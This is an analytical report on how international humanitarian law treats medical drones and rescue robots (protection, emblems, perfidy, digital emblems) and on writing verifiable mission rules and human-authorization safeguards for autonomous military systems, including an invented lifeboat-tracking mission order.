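Article 28 of Protocol I forbids states from using medical aircraft to try to gain any military advantage. The aircraft may not collect or transmit intelligence data, or carry equipment intended for that purpose. They may carry equipment used only for navigation, communication or identification. The only weapons allowed aboard are small arms taken from the patients and light individual weapons that medical personnel can use to defend themselves and their patients.

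The rule on searching for casualties depends on who controls the area below:

| Area | May a medical aircraft fly there? | May it search for casualties? |
|---|---|---|
| Land that friendly forces control, or sea that the enemy does not, away from the contact zone | Yes, without an agreement | Yes |
| Friendly-held parts of the contact zone, where the two sides' forward troops meet, or areas where control is unclear | Yes, but at its own risk without an agreement; the enemy must still respect it once they recognize it | Only if the enemy has agreed beforehand |
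| Areas that the enemy controls | Only if the enemy has agreed beforehand | Only if the enemy has agreed to the search as well |

A medical drone may therefore fly into the contact zone to collect a casualty whose position its operators already know, but it may not search for casualties there. This limits the value of medical status for search drones, because wounded soldiers whose positions are unknown are most likely to be in the contact zone.

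### Soldiers and machines in civil defense

Digging unhurt civilians out of a collapsed building may not count as medical work when a robot does it, but Protocol I covers such tasks under civil defense, a list of 15 humanitarian tasks that includes rescue, evacuation, firefighting and marking dangerous areas. Civilian organizations do most of this work, but Article 67 also protects military units that do it. The army must assign the unit to this work permanently, and the unit must do nothing else. Its members may carry only light individual weapons and must display the international civil defense sign, a blue triangle on an orange background. They may work only inside their own country, so Article 67 does not protect an army unit sent abroad for earthquake relief.

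Members of such a unit may perform no other military duties during the conflict, so soldiers cannot gain protection for temporary civil defense work as a vehicle can for temporary use as an ambulance. The K-2 brigade's rescue of civilians from a bombed house was a civil defense task under the Protocol's definition, but a combat brigade does not qualify for protection by doing such work briefly.

The ban on other duties applies to personnel, not to robots. Article 67 does not specify whether an army could withdraw a robot from a civil defense unit and arm it, but the robot's operator could not go back to flying attack drones in the same war.

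### How long each restriction lasts

| Who or what | Rule | Earliest lawful return to military use |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary medical vehicle, craft or aircraft | Protocol I, Article 8 | When the set period ends |
| Permanent medical vehicle, craft or aircraft | Protocol I, Article 8 | No fixed date; the authority would first have to end the assignment |
| Military hospital ship | Second Convention, Articles 22 and 30 | No procedure given; no military use while it is a hospital ship |
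| Merchant ship turned into a hospital ship | Second Convention, Article 33 | When hostilities end |
| Permanent medical aircraft that the enemy has lawfully seized | Protocol I, Article 30 | Never, on the wording: the captor may use it only as a medical aircraft |
| Soldiers assigned to civil defense | Protocol I, Article 67 | When the conflict ends |
| Equipment of a military civil defense unit | Protocol I, Article 67 | Not specified; no other use while the unit has it |

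The treaties do not explain why a truck may switch back the next day and a converted liner may not. One plausible reason is that protection for hospital ships relies on the two sides exchanging lists of names and descriptions, which would be worthless if the ships kept changing roles. Small robots are more like trucks, because they are numerous and look alike, and nobody exchanges lists of them.

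### Losing protection and regaining it

Ending a temporary assignment is lawful and returns the vehicle to its ordinary status. Misusing the vehicle during the assignment is a violation, and the vehicle can lose its protection early if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit "acts harmful to the enemy".

The treaties do not define harmful acts, but Gillard takes them to include any military use. Examples are firing from an ambulance or using it to move ammunition or able-bodied fighters, or to observe enemy troops and report their positions. Carrying wounded fighters, posting sentries and accidentally blocking a military convoy are not harmful acts. Gillard notes a minority view that only hostile acts count.

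The enemy must first give a warning, and specific protection ends only if the warning goes unheeded. Gillard says the warning must describe the conduct in enough detail for someone to investigate, so "acts harmful to the enemy" alone is too vague. It can go to whoever runs the vehicle, the authority that assigned it, or the forces misusing it, and ideally to all of them. Where appropriate, it must set a reasonable time limit, which depends on the danger. If someone is shooting from an ambulance, the limit may be close to zero, and some military manuals require no warning at all when troops return fire. If an ambulance is carrying weapons along with patients but poses no immediate threat, Gillard thinks the enemy should let it finish its journey.

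Even after losing specific protection, a civilian ambulance is still a civilian object. It becomes a lawful target only if its use contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Any patients keep their own protection, and the attacker must weigh the expected harm to them. Gillard recommends searching the vehicle and removing the weapons where possible. But Gillard's study concentrates on civilian care. An army robot without specific protection is ordinary military equipment, which the enemy can usually attack.

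The treaties leave open whether a vehicle can regain protection. Gillard argues that the loss of protection should last only as long as the harmful act, just as a house stops being a target when the fighters inside leave. Repeated misuse might count as one continuing act, in which case a pause alone would not restore protection. Lawyers disagree about whether the authority must formally authorize the vehicle again. Some have suggested that the side harmed by the misuse should issue the new authorization, but there is no known case of this.

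Gillard also expects systematic misuse of an institution's vehicles to undermine trust in its whole fleet and lead to more searches. That would be a particular problem for mass-produced robots, because an enemy who has seen one misused cannot tell it from the rest.

### Perfidy, misuse of the emblem and lawful ruses

Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that IHL entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. Article 37 of Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Its examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

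Ruses of war are lawful. They include camouflage, decoys, mock operations and false information, all of which can mislead an enemy without exploiting its respect for legal protection. An inflatable robot that draws fire is a ruse, but it would be perfidy to put a dummy on a robot's stretcher so that enemy soldiers hold their fire, and then blow the robot up among them. A human or software planner that applied only the rule that decoys are lawful might use a hospital ship as a decoy, which would break the ban on using such ships for any military purpose.

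The distinctive emblems (the red cross, red crescent and red crystal) show that a person or vehicle is protected but do not create that protection, so an unmarked ambulance is still protected. Article 38 of the Protocol forbids improper use of the emblem even if nobody is hurt. Gillard explains that moving ammunition in a vehicle marked with a red cross is improper use but not perfidy, because the deception is not used to kill, injure or capture anyone. Perfidious use of the emblem that causes death or serious injury is a grave breach of the Protocol. States outside the Protocol may not misuse the emblem either, because the Hague Regulations of 1907 already forbade it.

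Perfidy requires intent, so it is hard to apply to software. A robot marked with a red cross might approach a trench in rescue mode, detect a soldier, and switch to combat mode because its programmers never blocked that transition. If nobody planned the deception, it would be difficult to call it perfidy, but it would still be improper use of the emblem. Article 38 forbids "deliberately" misusing other protective signs, such as the flag of truce, but its ban on improper use of the red cross omits that word.

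Designers can avoid the problem by locking a machine in its medical mode while it displays the emblem. Someone has to remove or cover the emblem before the machine can enter any other mode. If the emblem is painted on, the machine therefore cannot switch to combat in mid-mission.

### Three hard cases

#### A supply robot that carries one casualty

If an army robot takes ammunition to the front and brings a wounded soldier back, the enemy may lawfully attack it on the way out. On the return trip, the soldier is protected as a wounded person, but the robot is protected only if a competent authority has assigned it exclusively to medical work for that trip. A short radio order might be enough, since Protocol I prescribes no form for the assignment, but an operator's decision to load a casualty probably isn't.

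The robot's protection also depends on what else it carries. It would keep its protection if it carried the soldier's own rifle, but a crate of drone parts going back for repair would break the condition of exclusive use. An armed escort, like the soldiers who walked the K-2 robot's route, is acceptable because the Protocol allows medical units to have one.

Even when a robot has been properly assigned to medical work, an enemy drone pilot may see only the robot that was hauling ammunition an hour ago. The robot's protection does not depend on a marking, but a pilot can hardly respect that protection without knowing about the assignment. A detachable red cross would help, provided the army has authorized it and someone removes it before the next supply run.

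#### A search drone that records enemy positions

If the drone's owners claim no medical status for it, the flight is an ordinary reconnaissance mission that also looks for survivors. The mission is lawful, but the enemy may lawfully shoot the drone down.

If they do claim that the drone is a medical aircraft, Article 28 forbids them to use it to record enemy positions for military use. This counts as collecting intelligence data, even if nobody transmits the recording. An enemy that forced the drone to land and found the breach could seize the drone. Searching in the contact zone without the enemy's agreement would itself be a breach, whatever the camera recorded.

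The case is harder when a drone's operators only want to find survivors, because its camera cannot film injured people without also filming the trench beside them. Article 28 forbids equipment "intended" for intelligence, so a camera installed for search should be acceptable wherever searching is. Greenwood warns that an enemy could still argue that a drone's sensors collect intelligence, or that someone could steal the data. Rego goes further in *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* (2026), arguing that even a medical drone flown with the most peaceful intentions collects reconnaissance. Rego would protect such drones only if their capabilities are limited to aid and rescue.

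The owners would have a stronger case if the onboard software kept the coordinates of people in distress and discarded all other data. The enemy could not check this from the ground, but might be able to by inspecting the aircraft after it landed.

Article 8 lists searching among the purposes of medical units, but it defines medical aircraft as transports, which carry people or supplies. A drone that searches and carries nothing does not fit that definition well, even though Article 28 assumes that medical aircraft sometimes search.

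#### An armed drone that swaps its missiles for a red cross

A drone stripped of its missiles and painted with a red cross becomes a medical aircraft only if a competent authority assigns it exclusively to medical transportation and authorizes the emblem. Its targeting camera would probably have to be removed too, because that is equipment intended for intelligence. If the drone then carries only blood or casualties, it is a lawful temporary medical aircraft despite its earlier combat missions.

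The army may later end the assignment, remove the red cross and rearm the drone. The Protocol does not require a temporary medical aircraft to stay in medical service for the rest of the war, although Article 33 requires this of a converted merchant ship.

If the drone scouts for artillery while it still displays the red cross, that is improper use of the emblem and a harmful act. If its operators use the red cross to get close to enemy soldiers and then kill them, that is perfidy. For the United States and Iran, which have not joined the Protocol, even a drone that used the red cross properly would have treaty protection only on a flight that the enemy had agreed to.

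### Machines with no crew

Rego notes that the 1949 Conventions have no provisions on drones. Greenwood wrote in 2022 that it is unclear whether the Protocol's protection for medical aircraft covers small medical drones. The wording favors including them, because Article 8 covers "any means of transportation" and does not require a driver. Greenwood also cites the commentary to a 2009 expert manual on air and missile warfare, which accepts that uncrewed aircraft can have specific protection on relief missions that the belligerents have agreed to. The commentary has less authority than the manual because the manual's experts did not adopt the commentary by consensus.

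The real difficulty is that several detailed rules assume someone is aboard:

- Orders to stop or land. A medical aircraft over enemy territory must obey an order to land, and a medical craft must obey a warship that orders it to stop. Greenwood notes that small consumer drones have no pilot who can answer the radio and no equipment for relaying the message. A larger drone or boat could pass the order to its operator, but not if the link is jammed. Under the Protocol, a "clear refusal" by a medical craft is an act harmful to the enemy. Silence from a jammed boat should not count as one, though a warship's captain may not be able to tell the difference.
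- Secret codes. Article 34 of the Second Convention forbids hospital ships to possess or use a secret code for their communications. Read literally, this would prevent an uncrewed hospital ship from encrypting its control link and leave it easy to hijack. The problem may extend to smaller medical craft, because the Protocol applies Article 34's conditions for losing protection to them.
- Weapons. Medical aircraft may carry light weapons so that medical personnel on board can defend themselves and their patients. A drone with no personnel on board probably may not carry any, except those taken from its patients.
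- Warnings. In an urgent case, Gillard expects the enemy to warn the staff on the vehicle. A robot has none, and its operator may be kilometers away at an unknown address.

The legal status of drone operators is a separate problem. Rego observes that a sniper's skills are quite different from a stretcher-bearer's, but flying an explosive drone takes much the same skills as flying a medical one. Rego compares medical drone operators with the auxiliary stretcher-bearers of the First Geneva Convention, who are protected if they meet the enemy while carrying out their medical duties. Rego leaves open the status of operators who do both jobs and proposes that medical units have dedicated operators. Critics might object that this wastes scarce pilots, but Rego replies that armies that want the efficiency of shared operators should accept the lack of special protection.

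Rego works from the 1949 Conventions, but Protocol I resolves part of the question for states that have joined it. Its definition of medical personnel includes people assigned exclusively to operating medical transports, even temporarily. An attack pilot could therefore become protected medical personnel for a week of evacuation flights, but a pilot who supervises a medical drone and an armed one on the same screen could not, because that assignment is not exclusively medical.

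### Digital emblems

Greenwood notes that a person on the ground cannot be expected to see a red cross on a fast-moving drone that weighs 570 grams. A machine-readable signal would be detectable from further away than a painted emblem. The original 1977 annex to the Protocol (copy in the Legal Tools database) already listed light, radio and electronic signals for identifying medical units and transports. D'Cunha and Vignati, in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026), report that some medical vessels and aircraft now use light and radio signals as well as the painted emblem.

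D'Cunha and Vignati, who both advise the ICRC, describe a newer project, a digital emblem that would mark servers, networks and data belonging to medical services or the Red Cross and Red Crescent so that military hackers could recognize and spare them. Like a painted cross, it would not block an attack.

The party responsible for a hospital's server would attach an emblem to it in a standard format. Before an operation against the server, an attacker's software would look for the emblem and check that it was genuine. One candidate technology, ADEM (Authentic Digital Emblem), makes this check possible with digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

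The ICRC wants no central body to issue or approve emblems. Each competent authority would decide when and where to show them, as with painted ones. The ICRC also wants covert inspection, so that attackers can look for an emblem without revealing that they are looking. Otherwise, attackers would have a reason not to check, because checking would alert the other side to a coming operation.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. The group's tasks include designing ways to bind an emblem to a particular asset and to let others discover the emblem. Once the standards are finished, the ICRC intends to work with states on adding the digital emblem to IHL, for example by amending an existing treaty.

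The exclusive-use condition applies to software too. D'Cunha and Vignati describe the protected systems of medical services as those "exclusively assigned to medical purposes". A server running one language model for both hospital supplies and military intelligence would probably not be protected, although medical data stored on it would keep its own protection. Running the two tasks on separate servers would solve this, even if both used the same model.

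The project concerns digital assets, so a rescue robot would still need a radio or light signal, or a future extension of the emblem to vehicles. Such an extension could suit machines on temporary assignments, because an authority could issue a signed emblem that names one robot and expires when its medical period ends, which is impossible with a painted emblem. But a signature proves only who issued the emblem and that nobody has altered it, not whether the robot is carrying ammunition.

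## Writing mission rules that a machine can follow

A signed emblem can show an enemy that a robot is on a rescue mission, but it doesn't keep the robot on that mission. To keep it on mission, people have to turn the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intentions into instructions that software can execute. The commander must also be able to read these instructions, because he or she remains responsible for what the robot does.

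The fullest attempt to write machine-followable rules for both rescue and combat comes from the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a way of writing mission orders and applies it to four scenarios, including a sailor who falls overboard and a hospital ship that gives off a warship's signals. The weapons manufacturer Raytheon funded the project and employed Wu.

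The researchers want to give robots the same kind of orders a navy already gives its crews, rather than moral judgment. Those orders include limits, and the navy trusts trained crews to carry out the orders and stay within the limits.

### How a step can end

In this method, a mission order is a finite-state machine, meaning a fixed list of steps (or states) with rules for moving between them. The robot carries out one step at a time, and the way that step ends determines the next one. There are three possible endings:

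- Success: the robot has achieved the step's goal, and usually goes on to the next phase.
- Failure: the robot cannot achieve the goal, and goes to a recovery or troubleshooting step.
- Exception: the robot cannot continue without breaking a constraint, and typically holds or waits for instructions.

If Q is the set of steps and E = {success, failure, exception} is the set of ways a step can end, the whole order can be written as a function δ: Q × E → Q, which gives one next step for each combination of step and ending. The same series of endings therefore always produces the same series of steps.

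The exception is the newest part. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) uses a test mission in which an underwater vehicle searches Area A, takes a sample there, searches Area B, meets another vehicle and goes home. If the search of Area A finds nothing, the vehicle should try Area B. If searching Area A would break a constraint, it should skip ahead to the meeting. The paper still treated a broken constraint as a kind of failure but suggested a separate ending for it, which the researchers later adopted.

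*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) also defines failure narrowly, as a problem that the robot cannot recover from. If an engine does not start on the first attempt, the robot stays in the same step and tries again.

### Why the researchers gave up predicate logic

The school's first underwater robot, Phoenix, went to sea in the mid-1990s with a very different controller. It used predicate logic, which can express general statements such as "for every ship, if it is a hospital ship, do not attack it." The controller inferred what to do from rules and facts.

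Phoenix performed well in its sea trials, but the experience convinced the researchers that no general method can prove such a controller correct for a given mission. No procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements in predicate logic. The program may also behave unpredictably if two rules contradict each other.

For their next robot, Aries, the researchers used finite-state logic. This let them check every possible combination of outcomes and confirm that each mission did what they intended.

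This check is feasible because a mission can unfold in relatively few ways. A mission with n steps and no loops has at most 3ⁿ possible paths. One version of the sailor-overboard mission has eight phases, so it has at most 6,561 paths, and the actual number is much lower because many paths end early. A computer can test them all, and a commander can read the 24 transitions that produce them.

Real missions often need loops. A patrol, for example, repeats the same steps. The researchers originally banned loops from the top level of a mission, but the 2022 paper allows them if a time limit guarantees that the mission ends. Other limits could be low power or a maximum number of passes.

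A finite-state machine can follow only the plans written for it, so its designers have to assign every unexpected event to one of the three endings. Brutzman and colleagues accept this loss of flexibility because they think commanders can take responsibility only for behavior they can foresee. The restriction applies only to the top level of control. Steering and search patterns can be as complicated as necessary, because the top level receives only the result of each step.

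### Checking an order before launch

The researchers write their orders in a structured language called Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, which software can translate into different robots' programming languages. An automatic check finds missing or badly formed entries. A second check uses an ontology, a machine-readable set of definitions of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and how they relate to each other.

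Two of these relations concern the robot's abilities. "canExecute" means a vehicle can achieve a given goal, and "canIdentify" means it can recognize when it is about to break a given constraint. If an order includes the constraint "stay a mile away from hospital ships," the check should reject any drone not listed as able to identify them.

In practice the check can be too permissive. The ontology language treats a missing fact as possibly unknown, not necessarily false, and Brutzman and colleagues report that a rule meant to set a limit sometimes leads the software to infer a new fact instead. For example, if a rule requires a sensor and none is listed for the drone, the software might infer that the drone has an unlisted one. In 2022 the researchers were looking at another standard that avoids this problem.

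### Sailor, lifeboat and pirates

In the first scenario, an uncrewed aircraft or boat launches when a sailor falls overboard, goes to the sailor, tracks them until they are safe, and returns. Meanwhile, the ship's crew carries out its normal emergency procedure. The robot's main constraint is to keep out of the way, and someone on the ship can take over the controls or order it to stand off.

The second scenario has similar steps, but the robot tracks a lifeboat over the horizon. The link may fail, so the order has to include default behavior. The scenario also covers low fuel and the possibility that another ship could take over supervision mid-mission.

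In the third mission, pirates in small boats are trying to seize a merchant ship. The robot finds them, approaches, classifies each vessel as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and issues warnings. It may attack only if a human commander has confirmed the classification and ordered lethal force. Some steps repeat, so the researchers add points where a person decides whether to continue. They leave open whether a robot that is low on ammunition should keep fighting until the end or stay in reserve.

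The order for the pirate mission covers both protection and attack. Whether the robot may use force depends on which step it has reached, so it can switch between them without a new order. This makes the switch quick, but an error in a single transition could take the robot from warning to attack. Separate orders for rescue and combat would add a decision between the two.

### The hospital ship

In the last scenario, an enemy tricks a naval force by making a hospital ship emit a warship's electronic signals. Brutzman and colleagues compare two sets of orders for the robots guarding the force.

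Under the first set, the robots detect the signals, treat them as a threat and fire at once. The researchers call the result a war crime and say the navy would probably have to stand down all its uncrewed systems. Lawyers might dispute the label, since war crimes generally require intent or recklessness, but the attack would be a disaster either way.

The second set follows the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of John Boyd, an American military strategist. In the "orient" step, the robots compare the signals with other evidence of what the ship is. They also need a person to confirm the identification and authorize lethal force. In the scenario they do not get this authorization, so they report the threat and start searching for whoever is behind the deception.

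The comparison is a thought experiment, because the researchers wrote both the orders and the outcome. It makes a good case against firing on a single type of signal. Because the second version adds both better identification and human approval, the comparison cannot show which contributed more. Even with human approval required, a person who sees only the false signals might approve the attack.

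The researchers also say that the second version defends the fleet better, but that is harder to accept from a diagram alone. If the signals came from a real warship and the enemy had jammed the radio link, the robots would wait for an approval that could not arrive. That is a real drawback, though a navy may well prefer that risk to sinking a hospital ship.

### Four levels of qualification

The scenarios correspond to four levels at which people could qualify a robot, much as navies qualify sailors for particular duties:

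| Level | Qualified for | Scenario | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Lifesaving in close coordination with the commander | Sailor overboard | Someone on the ship can take over at any time |
| 2. Intermediate | Lifesaving far from the commander | Lifeboat | Remote supervision, with default instructions if the link fails |
| 3. Advanced | Lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint throughout | Pirates | A person confirms each identification and orders any lethal force |
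| 4. Operational standard | Lifesaving or lethal force where an enemy may interfere or deceive | Hospital ship | As at level 3, with human confirmation also serving to detect deception |

The scale ranks lifesaving as the easier job and includes enemy deception only at level 4. But rescuers can also face deception, such as a false distress beacon that lures a drone into range. A wartime rescue robot would need level 4's resistance to deception without its authority to use lethal force, and the scale has no such category. The scale also doesn't test whether a robot qualified for two kinds of mission can change safely between them.

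#### What the researchers ran and what they drew

The researchers tested the sailor-overboard mission the most. They ran it step by step in two programming languages, with people entering the outcome of each step, and also set it up in the school's vehicle simulator.

For the other three missions, the 2020 report presents decision diagrams and pictures of the missions laid out in the simulator. It refers readers to a project website for simulation results on all the missions, and in one place mentions simulated evidence that all of them were correct. But it leaves for future work displaying the missions as they run, upgrading the simulator to handle the current version of the command language, and automatically testing every possible sequence. A cautious reading is that the researchers had simulated the first mission and mostly diagrammed the rest.

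They had not tried any of the four at sea and recommended field experiments. The successful trials of Phoenix and Aries support the general approach to control, but neither robot had ethical constraints in its software.

### The ethical governor

An earlier design came from the laboratory of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype governor, a separate component that checks the lethal actions a robot's planning software proposes. When the governor intervenes, it notifies the planner, which can look for another plan, and tells the operator which constraint the action might have broken.

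The checks use two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations come from the rules for the particular mission and specify when the robot must use force, such as "destroy missile launchers in this area tonight." Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission alone is not enough to justify lethal force. If F is the set of prohibitions and O the set of active obligations, the robot may carry out a lethal action a only if

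(no prohibition in F forbids a) and (at least one obligation in O requires a).

A robot that finds a missile launcher beside a field hospital might satisfy the second condition but not the first. If the robot finds an enemy truck that no obligation covers, it must leave the truck alone, even if an attack would be lawful.

Arkin's team designed this for combat, but a designer could also use it to write a rescue mode, simply by keeping all the prohibitions and leaving O empty. The second condition would then fail for every action, so the robot could never use lethal force.

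A designer could instead add a prohibition, "never fire," to the combat rules. The two versions would behave identically in normal operation. But if the file with the prohibition failed to load, the combat obligations would remain and the robot could attack, whereas a robot whose file of obligations fails to load holds its fire. An empty set of obligations matches the restrictive Sanremo approach to rules of engagement.

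It would also make some mistakes easy to notice. Under Arkin and colleagues' design, the operator has to inspect every obligation before the mission and tick a box to accept it. A rescue mission should have no boxes to tick, so an operator who sees one knows that an obligation from another mission is still loaded.

The governor only checks lethal actions, so it can stop a boat from shooting survivors but cannot make it stay with them. The duties to search, report and stand by need their own steps, such as those in the Naval Postgraduate School's orders.

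Overrides are another weakness. The design may let people, but never the robot, override a constraint in an emergency if they explicitly accept responsibility. In a rescue mode, an override would restore the lethal option that the empty set removed. Designers could disable overrides in that mode and require a new mission order instead.

### Authority that expires

Neither method covers in much detail how long a mission's authority lasts. A newer proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, includes that duration in the order. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each AI system as a legal object linked to at least one identified person or organization. Digital legal documents, cryptographically tied to the system, would set the terms on which it may act. Software would check each act against these terms and the law in force at that moment.

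The proposal covers AI agents in general, including drones and autonomous weapons. For defense, it treats the mission plan as one of these legal documents, so that the mission's authority lapses at set limits. It illustrates this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone.

Expiry would be especially useful for combat permissions, because a message withdrawing one may not reach a drone that has lost its link. A permission that ends at 6 p.m. or at the edge of a search area needs no such message, as long as the drone's clock or navigation is working.

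The order for a rescue mission should let different permissions end at different times. If all of a drone's authority ran out at once while it was the only thing marking a lifeboat's position, stopping would abandon the survivors. Authority to enter a certain area might end at sunset, while authority to relay a distress call might continue until help arrives or the fuel runs low.

All this remains a proposal. Blycha and colleagues list a formal specification, a threat analysis and empirical validation among their open questions, and discuss defense use among the architecture's limits. A fictional drone can show what the documents would contain, but not whether the checks would work on a damaged drone with a poor radio link.

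### An invented example: armed boats approach a lifeboat

The following mission order is an untested example written for this report. It combines the lifeboat and pirate scenarios with the governor's empty set of obligations.

In peacetime, a navy sends a drone to track a lifeboat with nine people aboard until a rescue ship arrives. The drone has a camera, a radio and a loudspeaker. It also carries a missile from an earlier patrol because there was no time to remove it. Three small boats approach with men carrying rifles. The men could be pirates, a local coast guard, or fishermen who carry guns for protection.

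These constraints apply throughout:

1. The set of obligations to use force is empty, and the missile's firing circuit is locked.
2. The drone stays at least 100 meters from the lifeboat.
3. It leaves the lifeboat only when the rescue ship confirms that everyone is aboard, when fuel reaches the reserve, when it has lost sight of the lifeboat for 30 minutes, or when the commander ends the mission.
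4. Only a signed order from the named commander can replace this mission order.

Another rule, which applies only while the drone is tracking, is that no unidentified vessel may be within two nautical miles of the lifeboat. The drone cannot enforce this rule, but a breach ends the tracking step with an exception.

| Step | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the lifeboat | In view: go to 2 | Search time or fuel used up: go to 6 | Route would enter closed airspace: go to 5 |
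| 2. Track it and report its position | Everyone aboard the rescue ship: go to 6 | Fuel at reserve, or lifeboat lost for 30 minutes: go to 6 | Unidentified vessel within two miles: go to 3 |
| 3. Film and call the vessels, and ask the commander to identify them | Commander clears them: go to 2 | Commander sees a threat, or five minutes pass without an answer: go to 4 | Shots fired: go to 5 |
| 4. Warn them that a navy is watching and recording | They withdraw beyond two miles: go to 2 | They are still approaching after five minutes: go to 5 | Shots fired: go to 5 |
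| 5. Hold position, send a distress call, record and await orders | Commander says to resume: go to 1 | Fuel at reserve: go to 6 | Commander ends the mission: go to 6 |
| 6. Return to the ship | Landed: mission complete | Cannot reach the ship: ditch away from people | Route would enter closed airspace: divert to a preset landing point and end the mission |

When the three boats come within two miles, the drone goes from step 2 to step 3. Any unidentified vessel has the same effect, so the drone does not have to determine whether the boats are armed or belong to pirates. If the commander recognizes the boats as coast guard, the drone stops counting them as unidentified and resumes tracking. If the link is down, it waits five minutes, issues a warning, and then keeps watching and calling for help.

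The order contains loops, since the boats might withdraw and come back, but limited fuel keeps them from repeating forever. Steps 3 and 4 can each take five minutes without a fuel check, so the reserve has to include at least ten extra minutes of flight.

A commander can read all 18 transitions in the mission order and see that none leads to an attack. This check doesn't prove that the missile can't fire, so the first constraint also locks the firing circuit.

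If the men start shooting at the lifeboat, the drone goes to step 5 and films, even though it is carrying a missile that might save nine people. International law generally permits force to defend others against such an attack, so a critic could reasonably call this order too strict.

The navy could add one obligation: if the named commander orders it, the drone must fire on a boat that is shooting at the lifeboat. The drone would then need qualification at level 3 instead of level 2. Without a radio link, the obligation would make no difference, because the commander's order could not arrive. With a link, it would save the time needed to send a new mission order, perhaps a few minutes. Those minutes could decide whether the survivors live, but every rescue order of this type would then include a way to authorize lethal force. It seems better to leave the obligation out by default and add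 it only for waters where attacks on survivors are a known danger.

### Can the machine tell when a rule applies?

The main objection to all these methods is that they assume the machine can recognize what its rules refer to, which is the hardest part. The rule "do not fire on a hospital ship" is easy to write, but to follow it a machine may have to recognize such a ship in haze while an enemy is sending false signals. In the lifeboat example, a drone that fails to spot a low boat among the waves will never leave step 2, even if its commander has checked the table carefully.

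Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that their work assumes a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognize when it is about to break an ethical constraint. They give some credit to a rival approach, which reasons by analogy with earlier cases, for at least addressing this problem.

The assumption matters even when errors are rare. If a detector misses 1 percent of the situations in which a constraint applies, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 such situations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, even if the order has been proved correct.

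Brutzman and colleagues require every constraint to be a question with a definite yes-or-no answer, which a person, a simulation or the robot's sensors can supply. Sensors can determine whether a vessel is within two miles, for example, but not whether an attack is proportionate. This requirement makes errors less likely and easier to measure, but it leaves many of the most important legal judgments to people.

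The "canIdentify" relation is a second safeguard because it makes planners consider whether a vehicle can recognize each constraint. But it records someone's claim about the vehicle. A drone that identifies hospital ships in clear weather might have the same entry as one that also identifies them at night, unless the planners define the constraint more narrowly or someone tests the claim.

A constraint can also require the robot to consult a commander before it uses lethal force. In the 2013 design, a vehicle that meets a possible legal or moral limit either aborts or refers the decision to a person, but it must first recognize the limit. Requiring approval for every use of lethal force is safer than requiring it only in doubtful cases, because the robot does not have to notice the doubt.

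The 2013 paper adds that there are few civilians underwater, so a submarine robot has fewer chances to make a terrible mistake. That is fair for the vehicles the researchers were building, but it does not help much with lifeboats, merchant crews and hospital ships, which are on the surface.

Arkin and colleagues stress that people can inspect what a robot "believes" if its rules and facts are explicit and it does not learn during the mission. They therefore keep most machine learning out of the governor. Investigators can use inspection afterward to find that the robot classified a ship as hostile, but they cannot use it beforehand to determine whether the classification will be right. Brutzman and colleagues also reject machine learning for following rules of engagement but accept that it can help identify ships. People may therefore be able to check the rules fully even when the information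 that triggers them comes from a statistical model.

Designers can limit the damage by deciding what the robot does when the answer is "unknown." The right default depends on the action. Before firing, the robot should treat an unidentified ship as protected. Before leaving a lifeboat, it should assume that someone is still aboard. A general rule to stop when unsure would be reasonable for a weapon, but it could make a rescue drone abandon the people it was sent to find.

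## Changing the mission and mistaking the mode

Defaults like these help only if the robot has the right mission order. A rescue drone that still has yesterday's combat order will consistently apply the wrong defaults. People therefore have to decide who may change a system's mode and how everyone involved can tell which mode is active.

### Who may change the mission

Changing a mode involves three powers: writing each mode's rules, ordering the change, and carrying it out. In the Sanremo scheme for rules of engagement, governments and senior military authorities write the rules, a named commander releases any permission marked "retained", and the crew acts on it. The scheme was designed for human forces but fits a robot quite well. All of a rescue robot's combat permissions would be retained, and the robot would only carry out the change, as a crew does.

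In war, several headquarters may share these powers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the US Army's Patriot surface-to-air missile batteries, while an air operations center in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defense, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes a British inquiry. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports that after Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense.

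The three powers are easy to merge by accident in software. If the program that carries out a mode change can also edit the rules file, a bug or an intruder could give a rescue drone permissions that nobody approved. A robot should therefore never be able to write its own rules. It is harder to say whether a robot should ever order its own change of mode.

### Control of each action or command in advance

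A commander can supervise a machine closely or give it orders and let it carry them out on its own. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call the first control and the second command. They argue that "meaningful human control", a popular standard for military AI, assumes machines have little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. They would build instead on mission command, a practice in many Western armed forces in which commanders set a purpose, limits and an acceptable level of risk, and subordinates choose the method.

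For a change of mode, control means that a person approves each switch when it comes up. Command means that the person giving the order specifies beforehand when the machine may switch, for example "if people are in the water after an attack, stop attacking and report them."

Mission command depends on subordinates who understand what an order is for. A lieutenant who hears of a ceasefire knows that the order to take a bridge no longer serves its purpose, but a robot can recognize this only if someone has listed a ceasefire among its end conditions. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this, rating machines "Yes and No" on several principles of mission command, depending on the context.

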